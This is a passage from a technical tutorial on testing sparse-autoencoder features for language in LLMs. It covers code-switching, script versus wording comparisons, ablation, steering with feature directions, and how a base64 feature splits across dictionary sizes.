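The same caution applies to French, which has no Unicode block of its own to serve as a proxy. The obvious substitute is a language identification program, but these programs need a sentence or more to work reliably. The program will label every token of a French sentence as French, including an English name or a number. A French feature that does not activate on "Washington" in a French news report would therefore score lower on sensitivity, though few people would call its inactivity there a mistake.

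### Putting a word of one language into a sentence of another

Character-based proxies also can't show whether a feature responds to a word itself or to the language of the surrounding passage. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* separates the two with code-switching, the mixing of languages within a text. GPT-4o generated five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and eight variants of each sentence with that noun in different languages. For example, an English sentence about a museum visit ends in "gallery" in one variant and "galería" in another. The experiment compares a language feature's mean activation on the noun at the end of the sentence with its activation on the noun alone.

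In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature responded to the preceding text as well as the current word. It was nearly inactive on French and Korean nouns alone and more active when a Spanish sentence came before them, though still less active than on a Spanish noun after a Spanish sentence. By contrast, the French feature fired less on a French noun after a Spanish sentence than on the noun alone, and the Korean feature did the same on Korean nouns.

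Both effects were larger in deeper layers, as expected if attention gradually adds information about the earlier words to the noun's vector. They were also larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, which the paper attributes to the similarity of Spanish and French. Script may also contribute, because Korean letters identify a noun as Korean whatever comes before it, while a French noun in Latin letters is more ambiguous. Shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation, since the Spanish feature hardly responded to the French nouns on their own.

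The same patterns appeared with Japanese and Thai sentences, and in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But five sentences per language is a small sample, and comparing a noun alone with a noun at the end of a sentence changes both whether there is text before the noun and what language that text is in. A cleaner test would put the same French noun after a French sentence and after its Spanish translation, so that any difference could come only from the sentence. The variants with an English sentence are a partial check, because they show what happens when the context is neither French nor Spanish.

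Two studies of unwanted code-switching, in which a model slips into another language midway through an answer, suggest that some language features also reflect upcoming tokens. *SASFT* (2025) collected answers in which models had switched unexpectedly to Chinese, and aligned them at the first Chinese token. It then averaged the Chinese feature's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before it sets small or negative values to zero. The average rose over the tokens leading up to the switch. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found the same gradual rise in all five models it examined, with a peak at the switch.

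This resembles the DNA feature's activation on the characters that introduce a sequence. When a French feature fires on the last English word before a French quotation, the activation may not be an error, because the model may already be predicting French. However, both averages come only from answers that switched, so they don't show how often the Chinese feature's pre-activation rises without a switch. The pre-activation can also rise without reaching the level at which the feature fires.

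### Shuffled words and different layers

A feature that depends on context might be responding to grammar, or just to the presence of many French words. Shuffling the words in each sentence helps distinguish these, because it destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary and script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* shuffled text in several languages, reran the SAE-LAPE search on it, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the original and new sets of selected features (the share of features selected in either set that appear in both).

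The overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, and somewhat lower for several languages in the Latin alphabet. A plausible reason is that a few characters are enough to recognise Thai, while telling French from Spanish or English depends more on which words and word pieces occur together. A candidate feature for French is therefore more likely than one for Thai to weaken when the words are out of order. Such weakening would mean the feature is sensitive to common phrases or word sequences, but it wouldn't prove that the feature represents French grammar.

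The layer also affects how much text a feature covers. Andrylie and colleagues traced the English features of Llama 3.2 1B through one sentence. In layers 4 to 8, the features fired on phrases and common word combinations, and one in layer 4 fired on segments that formed complete units of meaning. In layer 15, the features fired across almost the whole sentence. So a French feature from an early layer may skip tokens that one from a later layer fires on, even if both have the same label. Plotting the activations token by token over a few sentences is a quick way to see this.

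### A controlled comparison of script, wording and language

The earlier Serbian comparison comes from a larger experiment in which Karne also varied the wording and the meaning. Serbian text converts between its two alphabets without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script. The study used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, instructional and travel writing. Each appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. Native speakers checked them and corrected any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, which was 4% of those in English and 29% of those in Serbian.

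Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token in every layer. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap for each comparison. The final column converts this overlap into a number of shared features, assuming 22 active features per text, about the average in layer 31.

| Texts compared | What they share | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
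|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Language, wording, meaning | 0.73 | about 19 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Script, language, meaning | 0.63 | about 17 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Script, meaning | 0.50 | about 15 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Meaning only | 0.39 | about 12 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | None of these | 0.13 | about 5 |

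Changing the script replaced the fewest features, changing the wording replaced more, and changing the language replaced the most. Karne's "meaning" comparison changes script, language and wording together and keeps only the meaning. Its overlap was three times that of unrelated sentences and reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many of the active features therefore respond to content across languages.

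Tokenization explains little of the script result. Serbian needs about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin letters, but the difference in token count accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences. Depth in the model mattered more. The overlap between the two scripts stayed high until near the output, where it dropped sharply, while the overlap between Serbian and Russian declined throughout the second half of the model.

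The gap between 0.50 and 0.73 doesn't measure the effect of a Serbian feature, because translation changes the words as well as the language, and even an English paraphrase lowered the overlap to 0.63. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, so a change from French to Japanese might replace more features. Reading only the last token could miss a feature that fires on Cyrillic letters throughout the sentence, because most sentences end in a full stop, which is the same in both alphabets. Karne repeated the analysis with activations averaged over all tokens and found the same order of effects, although the averages varied erratically from layer to layer.

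The main dictionaries had 16,384 features, and Karne repeated the comparison with dictionaries of about 262,000. The order of the four effects and their pattern across layers were nearly the same, but every overlap was lower, which Karne attributes to sparser activation in the larger dictionaries. The overlap between scripts did not fall by more than the others, which is evidence against larger dictionaries generally splitting features shared by both alphabets into separate Cyrillic and Latin ones.

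The check could still miss a single language feature splitting. If two texts share 19 of the 25 features active on either, their overlap is 0.76. If one shared Serbian feature then split into a Cyrillic and a Latin version, the texts would share 18 of 26, an overlap of 0.69. A general decline in overlap could easily hide a change of that size.

The order also held in two smaller Gemma 3 models and with less sparse SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Karne again reports the highest overlap for script, but the mean of 0.48 falls within the range for wording, 0.4 to 0.6. The finding that script matters less than language is therefore better supported than the order of script and wording.

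### Why a small effect on the whole set can be large for one feature

Karne's second experiment shows that script can affect individual features even when most of the set stays the same. Karne took features with labels about content, such as "musical instruments", that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and tested them on the Serbian versions. In layer 16, they failed to fire on about 21% of the Serbian sentences in either alphabet. In layer 53, they failed on 26% in Latin letters and 35% in Cyrillic, compared with 7% of English paraphrases. The two Serbian versions have identical wording, so only the alphabet can explain the difference between their rates.

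Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text that were most common in the model's training data, since Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four. But in a manual check of 60 misses, the concept named in the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, so not every miss was a failure, and some of the features had been responding to something else. These are content features, but the same caution applies to language features. A sensitivity measured on edited French news, for example, may not hold for text messages or for French without accents.

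Features selected for a particular language appear to depend heavily on script, as the Hindi result described earlier suggests. In the languages that *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* romanised, the features for romanised text typically had an overlap below 0.3 with those for the original script. Their overlap with English features was near zero, so romanised Hindi doesn't simply activate the English features. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of features. Larger models showed the same separation although they could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text is unlikely to explain it.

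Part of the separation may come from how the study selected features. It chose them separately for each version of the text, and a cut-off can exaggerate small differences. With a threshold of 10% of tokens, a feature that fires on 12% of Hindi tokens in the original script and 9% in Latin letters would count only for the original script. Measuring the same feature's activations on both versions avoids this problem.

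Spanish was the exception, with a higher overlap than the other languages. It already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanising it can change little more than its accents. French would probably behave the same way, but a particular French feature might still depend on accented letters, which is easy to test by removing the accents.

### A checklist for a French candidate

These tests use only the feature's activations, and a few hundred sentences are enough for most of them.

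1. Measure specificity on a realistic mixture of text, separately for weak and strong activations, and compare it with the share of French in the mixture.
2. Measure sensitivity on whole French passages. List the tokens that the feature misses and check whether another feature fires on them, especially on common words such as "les" and on parts of accented letters.
3. Read the cases where the feature and the language identifier disagree before deciding which is wrong.
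4. Remove the accents from French text, and try English sentences with words such as "café". A feature for the language should survive the first change and mostly ignore the second.
5. Try English sentences about France and French sentences about other places. If the feature prefers the English sentences, it probably represents the country.
6. If the search did not include other Romance languages, test the feature on them now.
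7. Put the same French noun after a French sentence and after its Spanish translation. If the activation doesn't change, the feature probably responds to the word and not to its context.
8. Shuffle the words of French sentences, and plot the activations token by token. A feature that fires only on a few fixed phrases will lose most of its activation.

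## Testing whether the model uses the feature: ablation and steering

A feature can fire whenever the text is French and still have no influence on what the model writes. Ablation and steering test for that influence by changing the model's activations. Two 2023 studies of single neurons give the clearest account of what a unit for one language can do inside a model.

### Neurons for French and German

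Most neurons respond to a mixture of things, but a few respond almost exclusively to one language. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such neurons in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's proceedings, then trained classifiers to predict the language from as few neurons as possible. One neuron fires almost only on French text, although it also responds to French names in other text.

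They then fixed the neuron at zero on every token. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so many more could carry the same information. A tiny effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the language of the text.

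Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. One neuron, for example, fires on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. A French neuron could similarly help the model read "pain" as the French word for bread.

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced how the same 70-million-parameter model uses a German neuron in layer 3. The neuron separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. When they fixed its activation at its average on English text, the loss on German text rose by more than 10%. They used this average instead of zero because later parts of the model may rely on the neuron's usual level.

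Part of this effect is direct, since the neuron's output stays in the residual stream and changes the next-token scores. The rest is indirect and passes through later layers. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the activations of every later layer. Then they ran it again with the neuron held at its English average, but restored the saved activations. Since this kept the later layers unchanged, any remaining change in the output had to be direct. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and inserted the later layers' activations from a run with the neuron held at its English average.

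Both effects were large. The direct effect raises the scores of common German tokens and hardly changes the scores of common English tokens. The indirect effect acts through later neurons that detect the beginnings of common German token sequences and raise the score of the token that completes them. These later neurons activate only if the German neuron is active. On 189 three-token sequences, holding the German neuron at its English average more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues had selected sequences on which the indirect effect was large, so this result isn't typical of German text.

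Other neurons therefore depend on the German neuron. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this reduces errors from superposition, since a detector for a German sequence can't fire by accident on English text if it also requires the German neuron. A French feature might work the same way, and the list of tokens it promotes would then leave out much of what it does.

The study also found that accurate detection doesn't guarantee that the model uses the detector. At some point in training, 229 neurons could tell German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Even the main German neuron was a good detector well before the model relied on it. Its F1 score had reached 0.9 by the 13th checkpoint, but ablating it raised the German loss by only 0.4% at the 20th, compared with over 10% at the 100th. Some of the apparently useless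 neurons may have been backups for each other, since the experiment ablated them one at a time.

### Output weights, zeroing and pinning

Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on the features of their one-layer model. The SAE's training objective doesn't depend on what the model later does with its activations, so it can't explain why a feature that fires on Arabic script also makes the model predict Arabic script.

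They began by calculating each feature's effect on the score of every possible next token:

output weights of feature i = d_i W_down π L W_unembed

The matrix W_down carries the direction d_i from the MLP neurons back to the residual stream. The terms π and L approximate the normalisation step before the output, and W_unembed turns the result into one weight per token. For the main Arabic feature, most weights lie near zero, but a small separate group of tokens has much higher ones. These tokens are Arabic characters and partial characters, especially the bytes D8 and D9, which often begin a split Arabic letter. The DNA feature's highest weights all belong to tokens such as AGT and GCC.

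The tokens that the base64 feature promotes form a less distinct group, because many of them also appear in ordinary text. For example, "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. A French feature would probably look more like the base64 feature than like the Arabic one, since French shares tokens such as "on" and "pour" with English.

Output weights can exaggerate a feature's importance. The feature's activations may be too small for the weights to matter, or it may fire only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. The normalisation step may also be poorly approximated. Bricken and colleagues therefore also tested the features on real text. They ran a passage through the model as far as the MLP, subtracted one feature's contribution at every token, and ran the rest of the model to get its predictions.

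In a short Arabic passage where the feature was active throughout, zeroing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. In the examples examined, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

The remaining test, pinning, forces a feature to be active where it normally wouldn't be. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which it would normally continue with more numbers, then held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value and sampled the continuation. The prompt doesn't suggest Arabic, so any Arabic in the output must come from pinning the feature. Across the features they pinned, the generated text matched their interpretation of each feature.

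Zeroing the feature measures how much worse the model does on real Arabic text without it, while pinning shows how the feature can change the model's output where it would normally be inactive. A feature with several backups could have a strong effect when pinned but appear unimportant when zeroed.

### Does the feature describe the model or only its data?

Even an untrained network carries information about its input, so an SAE feature could reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

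Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained model, then trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling kept the values in each matrix but removed the arrangement produced by training. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

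How broadly a candidate French feature fires therefore matters. If it fires only on "les", it is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about French, since single-token features appear even after shuffling. A feature that fires on most tokens of most French sentences is harder to explain this way.

The SAE is trained on MLP activations, so comparing its dictionary with the one from the shuffled model shows how training affected the part of the model that produces those activations. The comparison can't show whether the rest of the model uses them. The evidence for that comes from the output weights, zeroing and pinning, which all depend on parts of the model that weren't in the SAE's training data.

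### Removing a direction from a larger model

Studies of larger models usually use directional ablation. For an activation vector x and a direction d of length one, the formula is

x′ = x − d(d·x)

The dot product d·x is the size of the component of x along d. After the subtraction that component is zero, and the model continues from x′.

Directional ablation removes more than zeroing the feature does. Suppose a French feature activates at 5 on some token, but the component of x along its direction is 7, because overlapping features and the SAE's offset contribute another 2. Zeroing the feature subtracts 5 and leaves 2, whereas directional ablation subtracts 7. Directional ablation also changes x on tokens where the feature is inactive, if other features contribute to that direction. It therefore tests the effect of the whole component along the direction, not just the part the SAE attributes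 to the feature, which is what zeroing tests.

Ablating a language's features mainly harms predictions in that language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by ablating each language's top two features, one layer at a time, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The increase in loss varied considerably between layers. *LangFIR* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 sentences per language that were not used to choose the features, and found the same selectivity for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, but not for English.

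Some of this selectivity follows from how the studies chose the features. If a feature is strongly active on French and barely active on Japanese, its direction usually contributes much more to French activations. Removing it therefore changes those activations more, and we would expect it to damage French predictions more. The damage to predictions is still informative, because later layers could have been unaffected by the change. A stricter test would remove an equally large component, along an unrelated direction, from the activations on the same French text. If the loss rose just as much, the French feature would be no more important than any other component of that size.

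*LangFIR* found that ablation generally increased loss more in later layers, and takes this as evidence that language-specific information is concentrated there. Two other factors could contribute. The features are much more active in later layers, so ablating them removes a larger component. And after ablation in an early layer, the model has many layers left in which to recover the language from other tokens or directions. The layer where ablation increases loss most is therefore not necessarily where the model first identifies the language.

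### Why a large effect does not single out one feature

Directional ablation has a further problem when features overlap. Suppose a larger dictionary has two narrower French features, perhaps one for news and one for conversation, with directions u and v. Their cosine, u·v, is 0.8. Removing u from v leaves

v − 0.8u, with squared length 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Ablating the news feature also removes 64% of the squared length of the conversation feature, so the loss on conversational French could rise sharply even if the model didn't use the news feature's own direction.

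The same arithmetic applies to the coarse feature that the two narrow features replaced. Suppose their directions, u and v, each combine a shared French direction c with a separate part, and these separate parts are at right angles to each other and to c. If u and v have a cosine of 0.8, each has a cosine of √0.8, or about 0.89, with c. Ablating either one therefore removes 80% of the squared length of c. If the model uses a single French direction, both narrow features will pass the ablation test because each consists mostly of that direction.

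Conversely, if the model has two separate but overlapping French directions, ablating a coarse feature that lies between them will damage both. We would expect a large, selective rise in loss on French text in either case, so we can't use it to determine which dictionary has divided French correctly. It does show that the model uses something in the region of activation space around the feature.

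Reporting the cosines between a candidate and other French features in the same dictionary would help, as would ablating only the part of the candidate that those features don't share. In the example, the unshared part of v is v − 0.8u, rescaled to length one. If removing that direction barely affects French, the damage from ablating v came mainly from the part it shares with u.

Overlap also makes it harder to remove several features at once. *LangFIR* subtracts their projections one after another. If directions u and v have a cosine of 0.8, removing u and then v from an activation that lies along v leaves 23% of its squared length, because subtracting the projection onto v puts back some of the component along u. Removing v first would leave nothing. To avoid this, researchers can make the directions perpendicular before removing them. If the features barely overlap, the order hardly matters.

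### What happens when two French features go together

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* also compared ablating the top two French features separately with ablating them together. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint increase was about equal to the sum in every layer. The paper calls the features synergistic and concludes that the features of any language have this relationship. That is a broad claim, since the French features show the effect only in some layers.

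One natural explanation is redundancy. If either feature is enough to tell later layers that the text is French, removing one does little harm and removing both does a lot. But the loss can behave like this even when the two features simply add to the same signal. Suppose the model is choosing between a French token and an English one, and the French token is correct. If the signal in favour of French is s, the loss is

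ln(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose each of two features contributes 2 to the signal, so that s is 4 and the loss is 0.02. Removing either feature reduces s to 2 and raises the loss to 0.13, an increase of 0.11. Removing both reduces s to 0 and raises the loss to 0.69, an increase of 0.67. This is about three times the sum of the separate increases, although the features don't interact. The loss rises slowly while the model has plenty of evidence for French, then much faster as that evidence runs out.

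This account also fits the results for the other languages. Ablating the French features hardly changed the loss on Japanese, so the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects were both small. The loss on Spanish changed substantially in some layers, but in six layers the second French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features. If that feature caused nearly all the damage to Spanish, also removing the other French feature would make little difference, and the joint effect would be close to the sum.

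The result suggests that the two French directions are not near copies. If they were, removing one would remove most of the other, and removing both should have only a slightly larger effect than removing either one. But the result can't show whether the model has two French features or one French signal that the SAE has divided between two entries. For the same reason, a small effect from ablating one French feature is not enough to dismiss that feature. A later section considers whether a group of features is a better unit than a single feature.

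### Making the model write French

*LangFIR* builds a steering vector for French by summing the decoder directions of the French features, each weighted by its average activation on French sentences. It then scales this vector to length one, multiplies it by a chosen strength α, and adds it to one layer's residual stream at the last token of every generation step.

In the main test, the model had to translate an English sentence into "a target language", with no language named. The experiments covered Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, with twelve target languages and three collections of sentences. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the average BLEU of those outputs. BLEU measures how closely a translation's word sequences match a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the target was French, and 80% of the outputs were in French with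 an average BLEU of 40, the score would be 32.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Selected SAE features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| Difference of means, no SAE | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| Difference of means over all SAE features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 30.8 |

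A few features are enough to change the language. On Llama, even the single most active feature for each language gave good results. But when features that also fire on random tokens were left in, the score fell by a factor of about 19, because the vector then consisted mostly of features unrelated to the language.

The results vary between languages. For French, the selected features beat the difference of means by two to five points on all three models. On Llama, however, they scored only 4.5 for Vietnamese and 2.7 for Dutch, while the difference of means scored 19.7 and 23.7. These scores were low mainly because the model seldom switched language, since the few outputs in Vietnamese had a high BLEU. *LangFIR* attributes weak results in some languages to SAE quality and to its settings, which it tuned on only Chinese, Spanish, French and German.

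If the steering strength α is too high, the model still produces tokens in the target language, but they no longer make sense. A language identification program would accept this output, so a steering result that reports only the output language can look much better than it is.

Steering on Llama worked best in the middle layers, whereas ablation did the most damage in the later ones. When a vector is added in a middle layer, the remaining layers can still turn it into fluent French. *LangFIR* suggests that near the output, the next token may already be determined. Neither experiment alone can therefore locate the layer where the model "stores" French.

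Naming the language in the prompt gave better translations than steering, which is not how the model normally chooses a language. The ranking changed when the task was to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language. Steering with the selected features then gave an average F1 score of 19.4, compared with 18.9 for the difference of means and 10.8 for an instruction in the prompt. After the long English passage, the models almost always answered in English despite the instruction.

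### Steering to improve answers

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, used steering to try to make models answer questions more accurately in languages other than English. For each language, they took the three SAE features whose mean activation differed most from the average of the other languages. They added the resulting vector at the last token of the prompt, in the final layer of Gemma 3 12B. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8% on a test of everyday reasoning in nine languages, from 45.6% to 49.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 54.8% to 62.6% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same.

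One might conclude that a stronger Italian feature helps the model to reason in Italian, but the position of the change makes this doubtful. After the final layer, only the normalisation step and the output matrix remain. Suppose the model must choose between labels A and B, whose rows in the output matrix (including any fixed scaling) are w_A and w_B. With a final activation h and a steering vector v, it chooses A if

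(w_A − w_B)·h + α(w_A − w_B)·v > 0

The term containing v is the same for every question in that language, so steering can only make the model favour one label more or less on all of them. If the unsteered model chose A too often, a suitable α would correct the imbalance and raise its accuracy without changing how it processed the questions. An accuracy of 54.5% on two-choice questions leaves plenty of room for such a correction, and Wang and Koehn chose α separately for each language to maximise accuracy on a validation set. With the same α for all languages, the gain on the reasoning test was 4.75 points instead of 11.3.

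The search over layers offers a better test. Steering in layer 6 raised validation accuracy on the reasoning questions by 13.9 points, slightly more than steering in the final layer. From layer 6, the vector passes through more than 40 further layers, so it could affect how the model processes the question, or it could just shift the balance between labels, as in the final layer. Swapping the positions of the two answers and comparing the results would help distinguish these explanations.

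### What it means that other directions work too

The difference of means, the main rival to SAE features in steering, needs no SAE. Its vector is the average activation on French text minus the average on English text:

v = mean of x on French − mean of x on English

According to *LangFIR*, *CLaS-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for language steering, found that this simple method consistently outperformed more complex ones. In *LangFIR*'s own comparison, the selected features did better by only 1.3 points on average.

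The SAE's formula shows how the two methods are related. Each activation is the offset b, plus the sum of the active features, plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. When we subtract the English average from the French average, b cancels out:

v = Σ (μ_i(French) − μ_i(English)) d_i + difference in mean reconstruction error

Here μ_i is the mean activation of feature i. A French feature has a large mean on French and a mean near zero on English, so its direction contributes heavily to v. The difference of means, v, would contain this direction even if nobody had trained an SAE to find it. If steering with v works, that doesn't count against the feature. We also can't conclude that the SAE has found a better unit than v just because steering with the feature works.

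The table above includes a version of the method that keeps the sum over features and drops the reconstruction error. On the two Gemma models, this version did nearly as well as the full difference of means, so the error term seems to matter little there. On Llama, it scored only 4.7, compared with 22.2 for the full difference of means. The part the SAE missed may be important in that model, although the two methods also used different layers after tuning. The Llama SAEs do contain useful language directions, since a few selected features scored 23.4.

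*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* combined the two approaches by using SAE features to decide when to steer. It added a difference-of-means vector only to tokens on which the language features were active. This conditional steering, applied in three layers, changed the language of the continuation more often than unconditional steering in one layer in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. It also usually did less damage to predictions in other languages. Because the steering vector came from outside the SAE, the results are stronger evidence that the features detect language than that their directions can change the output language.

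Someone with a French feature can test whether it accounts for the effect of steering with the difference of means, v. They first remove the feature's direction from v, restore v to its original length, and steer with what remains. If the model still writes fluent French, the feature is not necessary for steering, and other directions can produce the same effect. If the output stays in English, the effect came mainly from the feature's direction, though overlapping features could also have contributed. They then steer with the feature's direction alone, at several strengths, and compare both the share of outputs in French and the quality of the French.

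## How the base64 feature splits between 512 and 16,384 features

A French feature that passes every test so far can still split in a larger dictionary. The best-documented split is that of the base64 feature in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. They trained six dictionaries of increasing size on this model with the same L1 penalty weight, so that weight can't explain the differences between the dictionaries. Each dictionary came from its own training run, so no feature literally divided. Researchers infer splitting by comparing the finished dictionaries, and what they find depends on how they compare them.

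### One feature at 512, three at 4,096

The 512-feature dictionary has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of every base64 string. It promotes short, random-looking tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible continuations and activate the feature again. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three base64 features. One fires mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. Together they seem to cover the original feature's activations. Bricken and colleagues did not describe the base64 features at 16,384 individually, so the detailed evidence covers only the split from 512 to 4,096.

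### Why lone digits have a feature of their own

In base64 that encodes random data, each character is independent of the one before it. But the model reads tokens, and the way the tokenizer forms them makes a digit informative about the next token. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most common kind of tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly merges pairs into longer tokens, following a fixed list of merges. If the list merges 8 and 9 into 89, the string "Bq89mp" becomes the tokens Bq, 89 and mp, never Bq, 8, 9 and mp. A lone 8 is therefore evidence that the next token is not a lone 9.

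The output weights of the two features fit this explanation. The letter feature and the digit feature promote largely the same tokens, but the digit feature has much lower weights for digits. In a social media thread, co-author thebasepoint (2023) counted exactly ten exceptions to the match, which is also the number of single-digit tokens.

The rule is probably narrower than "no digit follows a digit". As Vieira and colleagues point out, this kind of tokenizer doesn't always choose the longest possible token. If it merges 9 and 0 before it considers 8 and 9, and has no token for 890, then "890" becomes 8 and 90, so a single digit is followed by a token made of digits. The digit feature can therefore safely rule out only another single digit as the next token. The thread also describes the letter feature as firing on everything in base64 except single digits, which would include tokens such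 as 89. The boundary would then be between single digits and all other tokens. This explains why the main base64 feature, which is the letter feature, missed single digits in the earlier tests.

Using the rule improves the model's predictions. Suppose the model would otherwise give the ten single digits a combined probability of 10% after a lone digit. Redistributing that 10% proportionally among the remaining tokens multiplies their probabilities by 1/0.9, which lowers the loss by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, after every lone digit. Vieira and colleagues prove more generally that removing impossible token sequences from a model's predictions can only improve its fit to real text.

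The same rule holds outside base64, so the model could learn it as a simple fact about pairs of tokens. It may still need a separate feature in base64, because a feature that promoted digits after every base64 token would conflict with the rule when the current token was a single digit.

Changing the tokenizer would test this explanation. If every digit were always its own token, a digit in random base64 would carry no information about the next token, and the digit feature should disappear or stop suppressing digits. Feeding the existing model the tokens 8 and 9 side by side would be a worse test. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) proves that such a sequence has zero probability in the training distribution, so there is no correct next-token probability to compare the model's prediction with.

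### Why some base64 strings have a feature of their own

The third feature was harder to explain, since it fired on some strings and not on others for no obvious reason. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". Decoding this token by hand takes only the table of characters in Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the technical standard for base64. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, and writes them as four characters of six bits each. Decoding reverses this:

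| Character | I | C | A | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the table | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Six bits | 001000 | 000010 | 000000 | 100000 |

The bits, joined and cut into groups of eight, are 00100000 00100000 00100000. Each group is the number 32, which is the code for a space in ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation. "ICAg" therefore decodes to three spaces, and "ICAgICAg" to six. Runs of spaces are common in computer code, where they indent lines.

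Brian Chen, another co-author, then ran the feature's examples through a base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, every one decoded cleanly into text, usually code. None of the top examples for the letter and digit features did.

Decoding works only from the right starting point in each group of four characters, so Bricken and colleagues chose the substring that gave the most printable characters. This makes finding text more likely, but it can't explain the result. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII. Twelve characters of random base64 encode nine bytes, which would all be printable about once in 7,500 tries.

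The model can recognise these strings without decoding them. Every ASCII code is below 128, so its first bit is 0, and the first character of each group of four must come from the first half of the base64 alphabet (A to Z and a to f). In random data, only half of these characters would. The model could pick up patterns like this, or learn that a few frequent tokens such as "ICAgICAg" occur in encoded text.

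The ASCII feature reflects a property of the text, because the same strings would still encode code with a different tokenizer. The split between digits and letters reflects the tokenizer. If a French feature split into one feature for complete words and another for word fragments, the tokenizer would probably be the cause. A feature that fired only on "l'" and "d'", which in French must come before a vowel or a silent h, would reflect the language itself.

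### Measuring whether two features match

Base64 strings are easy to recognise, so researchers could read examples to find the three features that the base64 feature splits into. For most features, they need to measure how similar an entry in one dictionary is to an entry in another.

The simplest measure is the cosine between the two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Calculating it requires no text, but both dictionaries must come from the same place in the same model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used it to match each feature in a larger SAE with the most similar feature in a smaller one. Some features recurred almost unchanged. Others had little in common with even their nearest neighbour, in meaning or in activations. Every feature has a nearest neighbour, so finding one doesn't show that the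 feature came from a split. The feature may represent something that the smaller dictionary didn't include.

The second measure compares activations. Run the same text through both dictionaries and list each feature's activation on every token, as vectors a and b. Their similarity is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The correlation does the same after subtracting each feature's mean, which makes little difference for rare features.

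Comparing features by direction and comparing them by activation can give opposite results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and fire in perfect proportion. The base64 letter and digit features come close to the first case. They have similar directions because they promote similar tokens, but they fire on different tokens, so comparing their activations would suggest that they are unrelated.

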